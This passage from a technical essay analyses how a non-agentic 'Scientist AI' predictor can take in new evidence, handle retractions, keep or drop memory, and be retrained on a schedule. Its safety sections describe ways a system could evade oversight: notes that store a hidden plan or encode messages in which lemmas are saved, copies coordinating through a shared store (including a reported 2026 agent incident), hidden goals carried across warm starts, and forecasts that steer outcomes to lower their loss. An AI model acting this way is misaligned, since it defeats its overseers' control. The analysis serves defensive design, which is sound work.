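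Tests of newer models cover only the prompt side of this comparison. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had trouble using a structure they had learned from their context on a new task. Most of the frontier reasoning models did reasonably well once the researchers stated the structure explicitly. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tests models on fragmented everyday records, such as messages and activity logs. Frontier models, including GPT-5.4, often relied on surface cues and missed hidden relationships. Neither paper also trains the same models on the same records for comparison, as the 2024 experiment did.

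If the chemist knows what pattern to look for, the scaffold can find it without the network. A program can go through all 4,000 assays of a family of compounds, count the positives at each temperature, and put the resulting table in the query. The table would take a few dozen tokens, and it is allowed as a fact under contextualization because an executed computation produced it. The program reads every record, so the ranking of search results can't distort the table.

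This fails when nobody thinks to count by temperature. Training on the records doesn't require anyone to name the pattern in advance. That is the strongest argument for retraining over retrieval, but the evidence that it works is modest. In the hardest of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3.5 was trained on examples generated by a mixture of two unnamed functions. It predicted the mixture's outputs almost perfectly, but when asked to pick out the two functions, it did better than chance but still poorly. A predictor may therefore forecast assays more accurately after retraining without being able to identify temperature as the reason.

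### Conflicting and retracted papers

A corpus of papers contains false claims, and the scaffold has to handle them without anyone checking each one. Suppose a chemist thinks it equally likely that a compound lowers blood pressure and that it doesn't. A paper then reports that it does, and such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true. Her probability should rise to 0.75. If the journal later retracts the paper because the data were fabricated, the report was just as likely whether or not the claim is true, and her probability should return to 0.5. It should not fall lower, because a fabricated experiment is no evidence against the claim.

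A search may return a paper and miss its retraction, because a short notice resembles the question much less than the paper does. The scaffold should fetch corrections and retractions by the paper's identifier whenever it fetches the paper. It also has to find the reviews that repeat the claim. If five reviews all rest on the same paper, the six documents together carry no more weight than the paper alone. A reader who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 3 six times and reach a probability of 0.999, and would still count the five reviews as support after the original was retracted.

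When papers conflict and none has been retracted, the four most similar passages may misrepresent the balance of evidence. A list of every study that tested the question, with its sample size and result, is more useful. The predictor still has to judge how much to trust each source, and its weights can hold information that helps. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes experiments in which models trained on conflicting sources learned more from the reliable ones. A frozen predictor's weights have no such information about a journal or laboratory that began publishing after its last training run.

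Someone may also plant text in a document to steer the model that reads it (prompt injection). Recording the text as "this document contains the following sentence" should reduce the risk, but Bengio and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their guarantees. A curated corpus helps because a person or an audited program decides what goes in.

Literature-synthesis systems run these steps over many papers to write a review with citations. An evaluator comparing such a system with human experts should give both the same corpus, including retracted papers and their retraction notices. Later measurements are a better standard for scoring the reviews than agreement with the experts, who may share any mistaken consensus in the literature.

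### Read-only corpora, logged answers and notes

So far, people have decided what goes into the corpus. A developer could also let the system add its own answers to it or keep notes on whatever it chooses. These options differ in how well they preserve the five protections against hidden agency.

| Protection | Read-only curated corpus | Corpus that also logs the system's answers | Notes that the system writes itself |
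|---|---|---|---|
| No plan carries over between queries | Kept, apart from what returns through published work | Weakened if answers are only probabilities, lost if they include text | Lost |
| No record of the system's own situation | Weakened if the corpus includes papers about the system | Lost | Lost |
| Copies share no state | Kept if the search ranking is fixed | Lost | Lost if copies can read one another's notes |
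| No training signal from consequences | Kept | Kept while the weights stay frozen | Kept for the weights, but notes on what worked can have the same effect |
| Repeatable answers | Kept if the operator stores each version of the corpus and index | Requires a copy of the log as it stood at each query | Requires a copy of the notes as they stood at each query |

Even with a read-only corpus, a system's answers can influence the evidence it retrieves in future. A laboratory may act on an answer and publish the outcome, and a curator may add that paper months later. This process is slow, and the curator can inspect each paper before adding it. The influence is less obvious when a search engine learns from use. If it ranks papers higher because earlier queries returned them often, one question changes the evidence retrieved for the next, even though no document has changed. The operator should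 freeze the ranking rules along with the weights.

Like answers fed back through the query, logged answers add no new evidence, and a predictor that retrieves them may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the predictor gives theory A a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the scaffold files this answer. If the next query retrieves it and the predictor treats it as independent support, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 0.94. If the scaffold files the new answer and the predictor uses it in the same way, the probability rises above 0.99 without anyone running another assay. Marking each entry as the predictor's own output would let an exact predictor discount it completely, but a real network might not. A log for auditors avoids this double counting as long as the search program can't read it.

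Notes help most with a long investigation, because the system can keep intermediate conclusions, failed approaches and a list of what to check next. They also remove the most protection that having no memory provides. The system chooses what and when to write and which later search will find it, so it could store the progress of a hidden plan and instructions for continuing it. If notes record which answers persuaded people, the system can adapt to the consequences of its answers without a change to its weights.

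Copies that can write to a shared store can also use it to coordinate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a common store while attacking the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents were working on tasks, whereas a Scientist AI is meant to be a predictor without goals, so the incident is weak evidence of how likely a Scientist AI would be to misuse a shared store. It does show that a developer can't assume copies are isolated just because the design forbids them to communicate.

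A developer who needs intermediate results to last can limit what the scaffold stores to items that a program can check, such as a verified proof or a calculation that gives the same output when rerun. Every entry would then be true, but the system could still encode a message in its choice of entries. For example, it can store three bits by choosing which one of eight proven lemmas to save. A fixed rule that saves every result that passes the check would remove most of that choice.

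## Retraining on the enlarged dataset

A frozen predictor can read a new assay from its query or from a corpus. But if a pattern is spread over thousands of records and nobody has tabulated it, the surest way to use it is to retrain on the records. In the 2025 version of Scientist AI, a retraining round updates two networks, and the order matters.

Retraining starts with the theory sampler, because new data change the posterior it samples from. The inference network follows, because it learns from worlds generated by the theories the sampler draws. If the old sampler drew theory A (80 per cent positive assays) and theory B (40 per cent) equally often, the network learned to predict a 0.6 probability that the next assay is positive. Retraining the network before the sampler would teach it the same prediction, because the sampler would still draw both theories equally often.

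Retraining the inference network probably takes most of the computation. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that learning how the world works usually takes less computation than answering questions about it. A modest batch of assays could be enough to change which theories rank highest, and the developer would then have to repeat all the simulation. So it is worth seeing how much a developer can do without changing either network.

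### Reweighting the stored theories

Suppose the developer has kept 1,000 theories drawn from the old sampler, 500 of them A and 500 B. Ten new assays arrive, eight of them positive. Each stored theory now gets a weight equal to the probability it gave to those results. Theory A gave each positive twice the probability that B did, and each negative a third of it, so the ratio of their weights is

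2⁸ × (1/3)² = 256/9 ≈ 28.4

The odds are now about 28 to 1 for A, a probability of 0.97. To forecast the next assay, the scaffold runs the frozen inference network on the same question under each theory and averages the outputs, weighted by the theories' new probabilities, which gives 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.4 ≈ 0.79. The network's outputs under a stated theory are not out of date, because what A predicts doesn't depend on whether A is true. They may be less accurate for theories that the old sampler seldom drew, since few training worlds came from them.

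Reweighting makes a stored sample less informative, because some theories now count for very little. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th stored theory. It equals 1,000 if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single theory has all the weight. In the example it is

(500 × 28.4 + 500)² / (500 × 28.4² + 500) ≈ 535

The weighted sample is about as precise as 535 equally weighted theories. A proportion near one half estimated from it would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.6.

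The loss is mild because half the stored theories were A, the kind the assays favored. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been A, the same ten assays would have left an effective sample size of 179, and ten more with the same results would have left 13. As evidence accumulates, the sample shrinks to the theories that agree with it, and a dozen or so are too few to cover the ways those theories might differ in detail. The developer can copy the heavily weighted theories and make small random changes to the copies, but then has to score each changed theory against the whole dataset.

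### Evidence that no stored theory expects

Reweighting can't help with a theory that the sampler never proposed, because there is no stored copy to weight, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the omission. Suppose no stored theory mentions heat, although the compound breaks down when heated, and ten assays on heated samples all come out negative. This result has probability 0.006 under B and about one in ten million under A, so reweighting gives odds of 59,000 to 1 for B. The effective sample size is 500, which looks as good as the earlier 535.

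A better check asks how probable the new data were before the update. Take the average probability that the stored theories gave to the observed number of positives, and define the surprise as minus its natural logarithm:

surprise = −ln [average of P(new data | T) over the stored theories]

Eight positives in ten assays had a probability of 0.156, a surprise of 1.9 nats, while no positives in ten had a probability of 0.003, a surprise of 5.8 nats. To find out how large a surprise is normal, the developer draws a stored theory at random, simulates ten assays from it, computes the surprise and repeats this thousands of times. The average surprise is 2.2 nats, and only about 3 simulated batches in 1,000 reach 5.8 nats. A batch with no positives is therefore either a rare event or a sign that the stored theories are missing something.

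Small batches can hide a missing theory. If the true rate of positives is 0.6, a typical batch of ten has six positives, and its surprise of 2.3 nats is unremarkable. A typical batch of 100 has 60 positives and a surprise of 11.2 nats, where about 3.6 would be normal. False alarms also occur. A developer who checks 1,000 batches should expect about three to be as surprising as the heated one by chance.

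The check can show that a theory is missing, but a person or the sampler has to propose it. Suppose a chemist suggests theory C, which matches A at room temperature and predicts 95 per cent negatives on heated samples. If C takes ten more bits to write down than B, it starts about a thousand times less probable. The ten heated assays favour C over B by a factor of 99, so C is still only about a tenth as probable as B. Ten more negative results on heated samples would make C about ten times as probable as B.

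The 2026 design doesn't keep whole theories, so it has none to reweight. Putting new records in the query serves the same purpose until the next round of retraining. The surprise check still works because the frozen Predictor gives each new record a probability in turn, with the earlier ones in its context, and the scaffold adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

### Starting from random weights or from the old ones

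Training from scratch on old and new data together produces a version that inherits no errors from the previous one and has no earlier training to forget. If a journal retracts a dataset, the developer can delete its records before the next round, and they won't affect the new version. The drawback is that each round processes all the data collected so far, so it takes more compute than the last. If an equal-sized batch arrives before each round, ten rounds process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches, while a method that reads only the new data processes 10.

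The developer could instead continue training from the old weights on the full enlarged dataset, which is called a warm start. Most of what the network has learned is still correct, so it should need fewer training steps. But a network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning, which is called loss of plasticity. Its weights may have grown large, or some of its units may have stopped responding, so further training changes little. In image classification, a small network trained first on half the data and then on all of it can end up less accurate on new images than one trained on all of it from random weights, even when both fit the training data equally well.

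Continuing to train an existing model can also work better than starting over. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes a project that adapted a model to other languages by training it further on a mixture of new and original text. The adapted model outperformed models trained from scratch. This approach probably helps most when the new field has little data of its own and much in common with the old one.

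### Training on the new data alone

The way to change the weights that takes the least compute is to train the old network further on only the new records, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before.

Forgetting has an exact meaning for a predictor that aims at the posterior. Suppose the old data are the chemist's eight positives in ten, which favour A by 28 to 1, and a new batch has four in ten, which favours B by about 46 to 1. Together they make twelve positives in twenty, so the probability of A should be 0.38 and the forecast for the next assay 0.55. A network trained to convergence on the new batch alone would give A a probability of 0.02 and forecast 0.41, because its training objective no longer includes the first ten assays. If training stops early, the forecast falls somewhere between the old value of 0.79 and 0.41, depending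 on the learning rate and the number of steps rather than on the evidence.

The best recent measurements come from language models. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages crawled after each model's training cutoff. Their main dataset had 6 billion tokens, equal to between 0.04 and 0.3 per cent of the models' original training data. They tested the updated models on Dai and colleagues' dated news questions, using a score from 0 to 1 that counts each possible answer equally. Five of the six models improved on questions from after the cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. Five also improved on questions from before the cutoff, with an average gain of 0.027. Repeat runs of two of the models differed by up to 0.015, so a gain of 0.01 or 0.02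 in any one model is weak evidence of improvement.

These averages conceal a good deal of forgetting. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 25.3 per cent of the true-or-false questions from after its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 13.1 per cent. Across 191 combinations of model, question set and training settings, Öncel and colleagues found that

share lost ≈ 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

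so on this line, a run that corrects 10 per cent of the answers spoils 8.5 per cent. Some of this may be guesswork rather than forgetting. A model that guessed on every true-or-false question, before and after training, would correct a quarter of its answers and spoil another quarter without learning anything. Fewer multiple-choice answers changed in either direction.

Only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in these crawls were new. The rest had appeared in earlier crawls, though the pages may have changed since. Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of catastrophic forgetting to this overlap, and say that any realistic update from the web would include it. A batch of new laboratory measurements would not overlap with earlier data, so a scientific predictor could forget more than these models did.

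Developers can create the same overlap deliberately by mixing old data into the new, a method called replay or rehearsal. *Small LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a small fraction of the original training data was enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Replay only approximates the posterior, because a sample of the old records carries less evidence than all of them unless training gives each sampled record extra weight.

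Every model's average score across 13 general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of where it started. The averages hid the largest loss on any single benchmark, a drop of 0.06 on commonsense questions in the OLMo 2 family, whose larger model had gained the most on the news questions.

Three of the findings bear on how to run such an update:

- The curated 6 billion tokens did as well as a broader set of 40 billion for two of the three models compared, and seven passes over the smaller set did no better than one.
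- In tests on one model, the learning rate that taught the most facts was about ten times lower than the one that most improved general ability. At the higher rate, factual recall collapsed.
- Training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals alone (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) recovered 73 to 89 per cent of the gain from full training in a 3-billion-parameter model. It took as long but used less memory, and an operator can undo the update by removing the added weights.

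Models that had already trained on more data for their size tended to gain less from further training, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between tokens per parameter and the gain. The correlation rests on six models that also differ in other ways, but it is consistent with a loss of plasticity. If the relationship is causal, each further round of training would make the next one less effective. The experiment did not include a model trained from scratch on the old and new pages together, so it can't show what share of the staleness loss further training recovers.

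### Streaming updates

A chemist who remembers a probability of 0.80 can update on the next assay without the earlier records. A streaming update tries to do the same with a sampler by treating the old sampler's distribution as the prior and multiplying it by the likelihood of the new data. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita, 2024) develops this approach for generative flow networks, which Bengio and colleagues suggest for the theory sampler.

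Such a network builds a theory in steps, for instance by joining one branch at a time to an evolutionary tree. Let p(τ) be the probability that it takes a particular sequence of steps τ, ending in theory T, and let Z be the total weight of all theories before rescaling. In the simplest case, the new network should satisfy

Z_new × p_new(τ) = Z_old × p_old(τ) × P(E | T)

for every sequence, where E is the new data. Training takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, squares it and drives it toward zero. The old data appear nowhere in the equation, since the old network stands in for them. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of update in the terms of reinforcement learning, with the old network as an anchor and the log-likelihood of the new observation as the reward. That "reward" measures fit to a recorded observation, so it does not break the rule against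 training on consequences.

Da Silva and colleagues tested the method on simulated DNA. They first trained the sampler on 1,000 positions in each species' sequence and then updated it on 100 more.

| Number of species | Possible rooted trees | Training from scratch | Streaming update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10,395 | 2,847 seconds | 1,280 seconds |
| 9 | about 2 million | 3,779 seconds | 1,714 seconds |
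| 11 | about 655 million | 4,822 seconds | 2,304 seconds |

The streaming update was about as accurate as retraining from scratch. It read a tenth as much data as the first round but took almost half as long as retraining from scratch, so reading the data accounts for only part of the run time. The update should save more time as the old dataset grows.

Errors can carry over from one round to the next. Da Silva and colleagues prove that a sampler's error after an update is at most the error it makes in that round plus the error it inherits, with both measured in log probabilities. The measure gives most weight to theories that the new posterior favours. If the old posterior gave one of these theories a low probability, a small mistake about it can become a large one.

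Suppose a theory should have a probability of 0.01 but the old sampler gives it 0.0001. The error would be hard to notice because the distributions differ by only about one percentage point. New data then favour the theory by 1,000 to 1 over the rest. Its probability should rise to 0.91, but the streaming update gives it 0.09. A second batch that favours it just as strongly would raise the streaming figure to 0.99, so enough evidence eventually corrects the error unless the old sampler gave the theory a probability of zero.

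In the DNA tests, the sampler's accuracy fell as the number of updates grew. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this mostly to the posterior, which concentrates on fewer trees as data accumulate and so becomes harder to learn. Their explanation is supported by a toy task in which they squared the target distribution to sharpen its peaks. The error rose from 0.13 to 0.55 for one version of their method and from 0.21 to 0.36 for the other, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Sharper peaks would also make training from scratch harder, so a sampler may need more computation per round as data accumulate, beyond what the extra records require.

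They accept that inherited errors may eventually force a return to an earlier version or to the full dataset. They also leave open how to update the sampler when the objects it builds change size, for example when biologists add a species to the tree. This gap matters more than the modest scale of the tests, because scientists keep adding new compounds, instruments and mechanisms to their theories. Retractions are also awkward, because to remove a fabricated batch the developer has to divide its likelihood back out, which requires the original records and leaves the accumulated approximation errors in place.

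| Method | Cost | Forgetting | Error carried into the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting stored theories | One likelihood for each theory | None among the stored theories | The effective sample shrinks, and missing theories stay missing |
| Training from scratch on all data | Highest, and grows with the dataset | None | None |
| Warm start on all data | Lower if fewer steps are enough | Little, because the old data are still there | Old errors may persist, and the network may learn less readily |
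| Old weights, new data only | Lowest of the training methods | Highest, unless the developer adds replay | Each round adds its own losses |
| Streaming update | Under half of training from scratch in the DNA tests | Whatever the old sampler got wrong or left out | Errors can add up from round to round |

All five methods apply to the sampler or to a network trained directly on data. In the two-part design, the developer must still either retrain the inference network on worlds from the new theories or keep averaging its answers over reweighted ones.

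### How the starting weights affect the safety argument

Starting from old weights also changes what a developer can claim about safety. In Bengio and colleagues' bound, C_bad × R_shell, R_shell is the largest dangerous share of any loss band at the start of training, and C_bad caps how much training can raise that share. The argument that R_shell is small assumes that training starts from random networks, most of which have no coordinated pattern of errors.

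If a round starts from a single set of old weights, only one band contains a starting network, and the dangerous share of that band is either 1 or 0. The bound is useless if the share is 1, and if it is 0, the bound implies that training can never produce a dangerous network. That result holds only if C_bad exists, and assuming so now amounts to assuming the conclusion. The theorem also requires that training produce only networks that the starting distribution could have produced, and a run that starts from a single point breaks this condition as soon as it changes a weight.

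A developer could repair the argument by treating the whole chain of rounds, back to the first random weights, as one training run. C_bad would then have to cover every round, and the developer would have to show that none of them made dangerous networks more common. Training from scratch avoids this problem because each round starts from new random weights.

A warm start can also pass on dispositions from the old weights. For example, a hidden goal in the first version may persist through many versions, leaving time for a plan that spans several of them. A fresh run may also go wrong, but there is no reason to expect it to go wrong in the same way. Bengio and colleagues rule out starting from a pretrained language model, except in experiments. An earlier Predictor is a better starting point, but its safety depends on how it was trained.

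### Weights that learn during use

In all the methods so far, the developer closes the dataset before training starts, and nobody uses the new version until training ends. These two conditions matter more than how often the weights change. The weather network can meet both even though it is refitted every hour. A network that adjusts itself to its users' reactions meets neither, even if it does so only once a month.

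*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes how learning has spread from a single training stage to pre-training, post-training and deployment. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights to the material in the current query before answering. If the operator then discards the adjusted weights, the next query starts from the same frozen network, so the system is still stateless and the adjustment is just a compute-heavy way of processing the query. Auditors can replay an answer from the original weights and the query, but their tests have to include the adjustment step because it can change behaviour.

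If the system keeps the adjusted weights, they become a memory. Other designs go further. Nested models have some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, and self-editing models write the examples for their own next update. The table compares such designs, where changes last, with the fixed-data methods.

| Protection | Reweighting stored theories | Training from scratch | Warm start, new data only or streaming | Lasting changes during use |
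|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan carries over between queries | Kept | Kept | Kept within a version, but a hidden goal can pass to the next one | Lost |
| No record of the system's own situation | Weakened if the new data describe how people used earlier answers | Weakened in the same way | Weakened in the same way | Lost |
| Copies share no state | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost if copies pool their updates |
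| No training signal from consequences | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless the developer picks the starting version by its results in use | Lost if updates depend on what followed from its answers |
| Repeatable answers | Kept if the operator stores the list of weights | Kept within a version | Kept within a version | Lost unless the operator saves the network after every update |

If a thousand copies of a model each learn from their own users and don't pool their updates, they become different networks, and the developer has tested none of them in its current form.

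How learning in use creates a preference for influence depends on the kind of update. In the random walk where any published probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true chance of an upward step, an ordinary weight update treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast slightly toward it. These moves cancel out on average because the forecast already matches the chance, so the forecast wanders without being pulled in a particular direction.

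The result changes if the system judges whole networks, or whole edits, by how well they score afterwards. A forecast of 1/2 is correct and has an average log loss of 0.69 nats per step. A forecast of 3/4 is also correct, because publishing it makes the true probability 3/4, and its average loss is only 0.56. Selection by live score therefore favours networks whose forecasts push the probability far from 1/2 in either direction. A self-editing model that keeps the edits with the best later results selects this way automatically, perhaps many times a day, with nobody reviewing each choice.

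A developer who wants to update the weights more often than full retraining rounds allow can get some of the benefit without these losses. The scaffold collects new records, then the developer closes the batch and trains a small set of added weights on it, along with some replayed old data. Nobody uses the result until it has passed its tests. If something looks wrong, the operator removes the added weights and returns to the version that passed before.

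## Deciding how often to retrain

A frozen predictor goes further out of date every month, and every retraining round costs compute and testing. A short calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose that t months after the last round, staleness costs users an amount a × t per month. Over an interval of τ months this adds up to aτ²/2. Each round costs C, which covers both compute and safety assurance, so the average cost per month is

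aτ/2 + C/τ

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when a/2 = C/τ², which gives

τ = √(2C/a)

If each round of retraining costs C = $200,000 and the monthly cost of staleness grows by a = $4,000 every month, the best interval between rounds is 10 months. The average cost is then $40,000 a month, half from staleness and half from the rounds. If cheaper training and testing cut C to $50,000, the best interval falls to 5 months and the average cost to $20,000 a month.

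The developer can estimate a by comparing frozen and updated versions. If the staleness loss grows by 0.004 nats per forecast each month, users ask for 1,000 forecasts a month, and each lost nat costs them a thousand dollars, then a is 4. The estimate should include only the loss that the query and the corpus fail to recover. If they recover three-quarters of it, a falls to 1 and the best interval doubles to 20 months. The estimate should also exclude errors on questions that nobody asks. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures staleness by a model's errors near the queries people send.

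Rough estimates are good enough for choosing a retraining interval, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the average cost by only 25 per cent, from 40 to 50. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024 and GPT-5.4's end eleven months later, in August 2025. A company can release a new version without newer data, so release dates are a poor guide to how often it updates its training data.

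### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that evidence arrives steadily. Suppose instead that a discovery in month 2 immediately adds 50 a month to the cost of the old version's errors. Waiting for the scheduled round in month 10 would cost an extra 400, twice the price of a round. If the discovery is a single fact, the scaffold can put it in the query without a new round. If it changes how thousands of old results fit together, the developer should retrain early.

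In some fields, the loss from staleness also has a ceiling. The chemist's frozen forecast could never lose more than 0.086 nats on average, however many assays it missed. Suppose the monthly loss at first rises by 4 each month but levels off at 20, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) every five months. Replacing a fully stale model then saves 20 a month at first, and the saving fades as the new version goes out of date, for a total of 20 × 5 = 100. If a retraining round costs 200, no interval makes it worthwhile, although the formula gives ten months.

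When each round trains from scratch, the compute it needs also grows with the dataset. *The Challenger* (2025), which analyses when new data justify switching models, compares evenly spaced rounds with rounds whose spacing grows by a constant factor. Over 64 months, a monthly schedule has 64 rounds, while a schedule that doubles the elapsed time (months 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) has seven. If each month brings one batch of data, the monthly rounds process 2,080 batches and the doubling rounds 127. Doubling suits a question with a fixed answer, where each new record adds less than the one before. In a field that keeps producing new compounds and mechanisms, it would eventually leave the predictor years out of date.

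Training and testing also take time. If they take three months, every version is three months out of date when it is released, which adds 12 a month to the average cost. This doesn't change the best interval, because the extra cost is the same however often the developer retrains.

A system with a short remaining life may not need retraining at all. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide the remaining time into T steps and prove that the best schedule has at most

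T − √(α/L)

rounds. Here α is the cost of a round divided by the cost of one unit of average loss over a step, and L is the most that one step's newer data can reduce the average loss. In the example, α/L is 200/4 = 50, so a system with eight months left should not have another round. The bound is loose. With twelve months left it permits four rounds, but under the linear model even a single round at the halfway point would save only 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 and cost 200. A round pays for itself only if more than about 14 months remain.

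### Calendars and triggers

A developer can schedule retraining rounds in advance or start one when some measurement crosses a threshold. The last section's checks can trigger a round when a batch of records is far more surprising than the stored theories predict, or when the effective sample size of those theories is too low for reweighting. The strongest reason to retrain is new evidence that refutes a theory that held most of the posterior, because the inference network learned its answers largely from worlds in which that theory was true.

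Published comparisons of retraining on a fixed schedule and retraining when a trigger fires disagree, and they come from industrial models much smaller than a scientific predictor. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a vendor's paper about its own product, reports that in a synthetic test, triggering retraining on errors gave a better trade-off between error and number of retraining rounds. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) describes a team that chose a schedule because a drift trigger fires only after the model has made bad predictions, and because a schedule let them plan computing and maintenance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares periodic retraining with a monitoring loop on simulated data streams. The loop cost more on two kinds of drift and less on a third. Once retraining had a real cost, the paper no longer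 detected a disadvantage for the loop, which also cost less on streams without drift.

A fixed retraining schedule works badly if it assumes the wrong rate of change. *ERRAND* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, deciding when an AI agent should recheck facts in its memory. A policy that used fixed half-lives from the literature scored 68.3 per cent when facts changed slowly and 46.7 per cent when they changed ten times as often. Eager rechecking scored 66.0 and 62.5 per cent respectively. Where little changes, frequent updates waste money. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found no significant loss of accuracy from retraining less often.

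Triggers can also waste money. Regol and colleagues report that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive, because they test whether the data have changed without considering the cost of retraining. Their method decides when to retrain by forecasting the errors of the current model and of future models, along with the uncertainty of each forecast. It outperformed the alternatives on seven classification datasets, two of them synthetic. It learns from the records of perhaps 10 to 20 past models, which a developer of a large predictor won't have. The developer could produce such records by training small versions on data up to earlier dates.

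A simpler trigger, using the same costs as the formula, is to retrain when the estimated staleness cost accumulated since the last round reaches C. In the linear example, this happens in month 10, since 4 × 10²/2 = 200. If the discovery adds 50 a month from month 2, the total reaches 200 in month 5, with 150 from the discovery and 50 from ordinary staleness. That is five months earlier than the calendar schedule but three months after the discovery. Regol and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, CARA, that can similarly retrain based on estimated cumulative staleness.

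A scientific predictor can avoid some of this delay because it doesn't have to wait for a user to rely on a bad forecast. The scaffold can run the surprise check on each new measurement as it arrives, even if no one had asked about that compound. A reasonable schedule sets a latest date for the next round of retraining and moves it earlier if a trigger fires.

### Updating one field at a time

Evidence goes out of date faster in some fields than in others. Suppose a fast-moving field accounts for 3.6 of the total a = 4 and the rest of the predictor's subjects for 0.4. Retraining everything every ten months costs an average of 40 a month. If the developer could instead update each part separately at 45 per update, the best intervals would be 5 months for the fast field and 15 for the rest. The average monthly costs would be 18 and 6, for a total of 24.

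The saving depends on each update being much cheaper than a full round. If a partial update costs more than 125, retraining the whole model is cheaper. Testing could easily push the cost that high, because a change to the chemistry weights can alter answers about medicine. The update may also need to change answers in other fields. When new assays show that a compound blocks an enzyme, the estimate of its risk to the heart should change too, and so should the guardrail's estimate of the danger of recommending it. A developer who updates only chemistry therefore needs to test the model on questions that combine chemistry with other subjects, particularly questions about harm.

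### When forecasts change the data

People act on forecasts, so the data for the next round can depend on the version in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this feedback a mathematical form. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for that model's loss on a data point z. Repeated retraining fits each model to the data that appeared while its predecessor was in use:

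θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₖ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces.

Suppose a predictor publishes a forecast of monthly orders for a reagent. Laboratories that see a high forecast stock up, so orders average 10 plus half the forecast. If the first forecast is 0, orders average 10, and a version retrained on that month's data forecasts 10. Orders then average 15, and later versions forecast 15, 17.5 and so on towards 20. A forecast of 20 produces average orders of 20, so retraining no longer changes it.

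Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining settles down like this. Their condition uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. (They use the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.)
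- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point.
- The smoothness β is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

and each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For the reagent forecasts with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is one half, so each round halves the distance to 20.

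If orders averaged 10 plus one and a half times the forecast, the forecasts would climb from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and keep growing without limit. Retraining can also fail to settle when the reaction is too abrupt, as in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, where the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. They also show that if the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weak the reaction is. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network like the Predictor. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. This is closer to how people react, because they see only the forecasts.

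Keeping old data can steady retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. For example, suppose that high forecasts discourage orders, which average 44 minus 1.2 times the forecast, so the stable forecast is 20. If a developer starts from 15 and trains only on the latest data, the next forecasts are 26, 12.8, 28.6 and 9.6, and the swings keep widening. Training on all the batches so far gives 26, 19.4 and 19.8. When the reaction reinforces the forecast, as in the first reagent example, old data slow the climb, and the forecasts are 10, 12.5 and 13.75.

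A stable model does not always have the lowest loss. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, using illustrative numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, plus 0.2 times the amount by which the published forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast is 0.625, and the coin then lands heads 62.5 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 0.667, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3 per cent of the time. This forecast is less accurate as a description, but it makes the coin slightly more biased and therefore easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 for the stable forecast.

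The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to reduce the loss. Learning fits the model to the existing data, while steering changes the data so that they are easier to predict. Raising the forecast from 0.625 to 0.667 adds 0.0017 to the loss on the existing data but reduces the loss by 0.0028 through its effect on the coin. In this example, ordinary retraining ends at the accurate forecast of 0.625, while a developer who tries many forecasts and keeps the one that scores best in use ends at the exaggerated forecast of 0.667.

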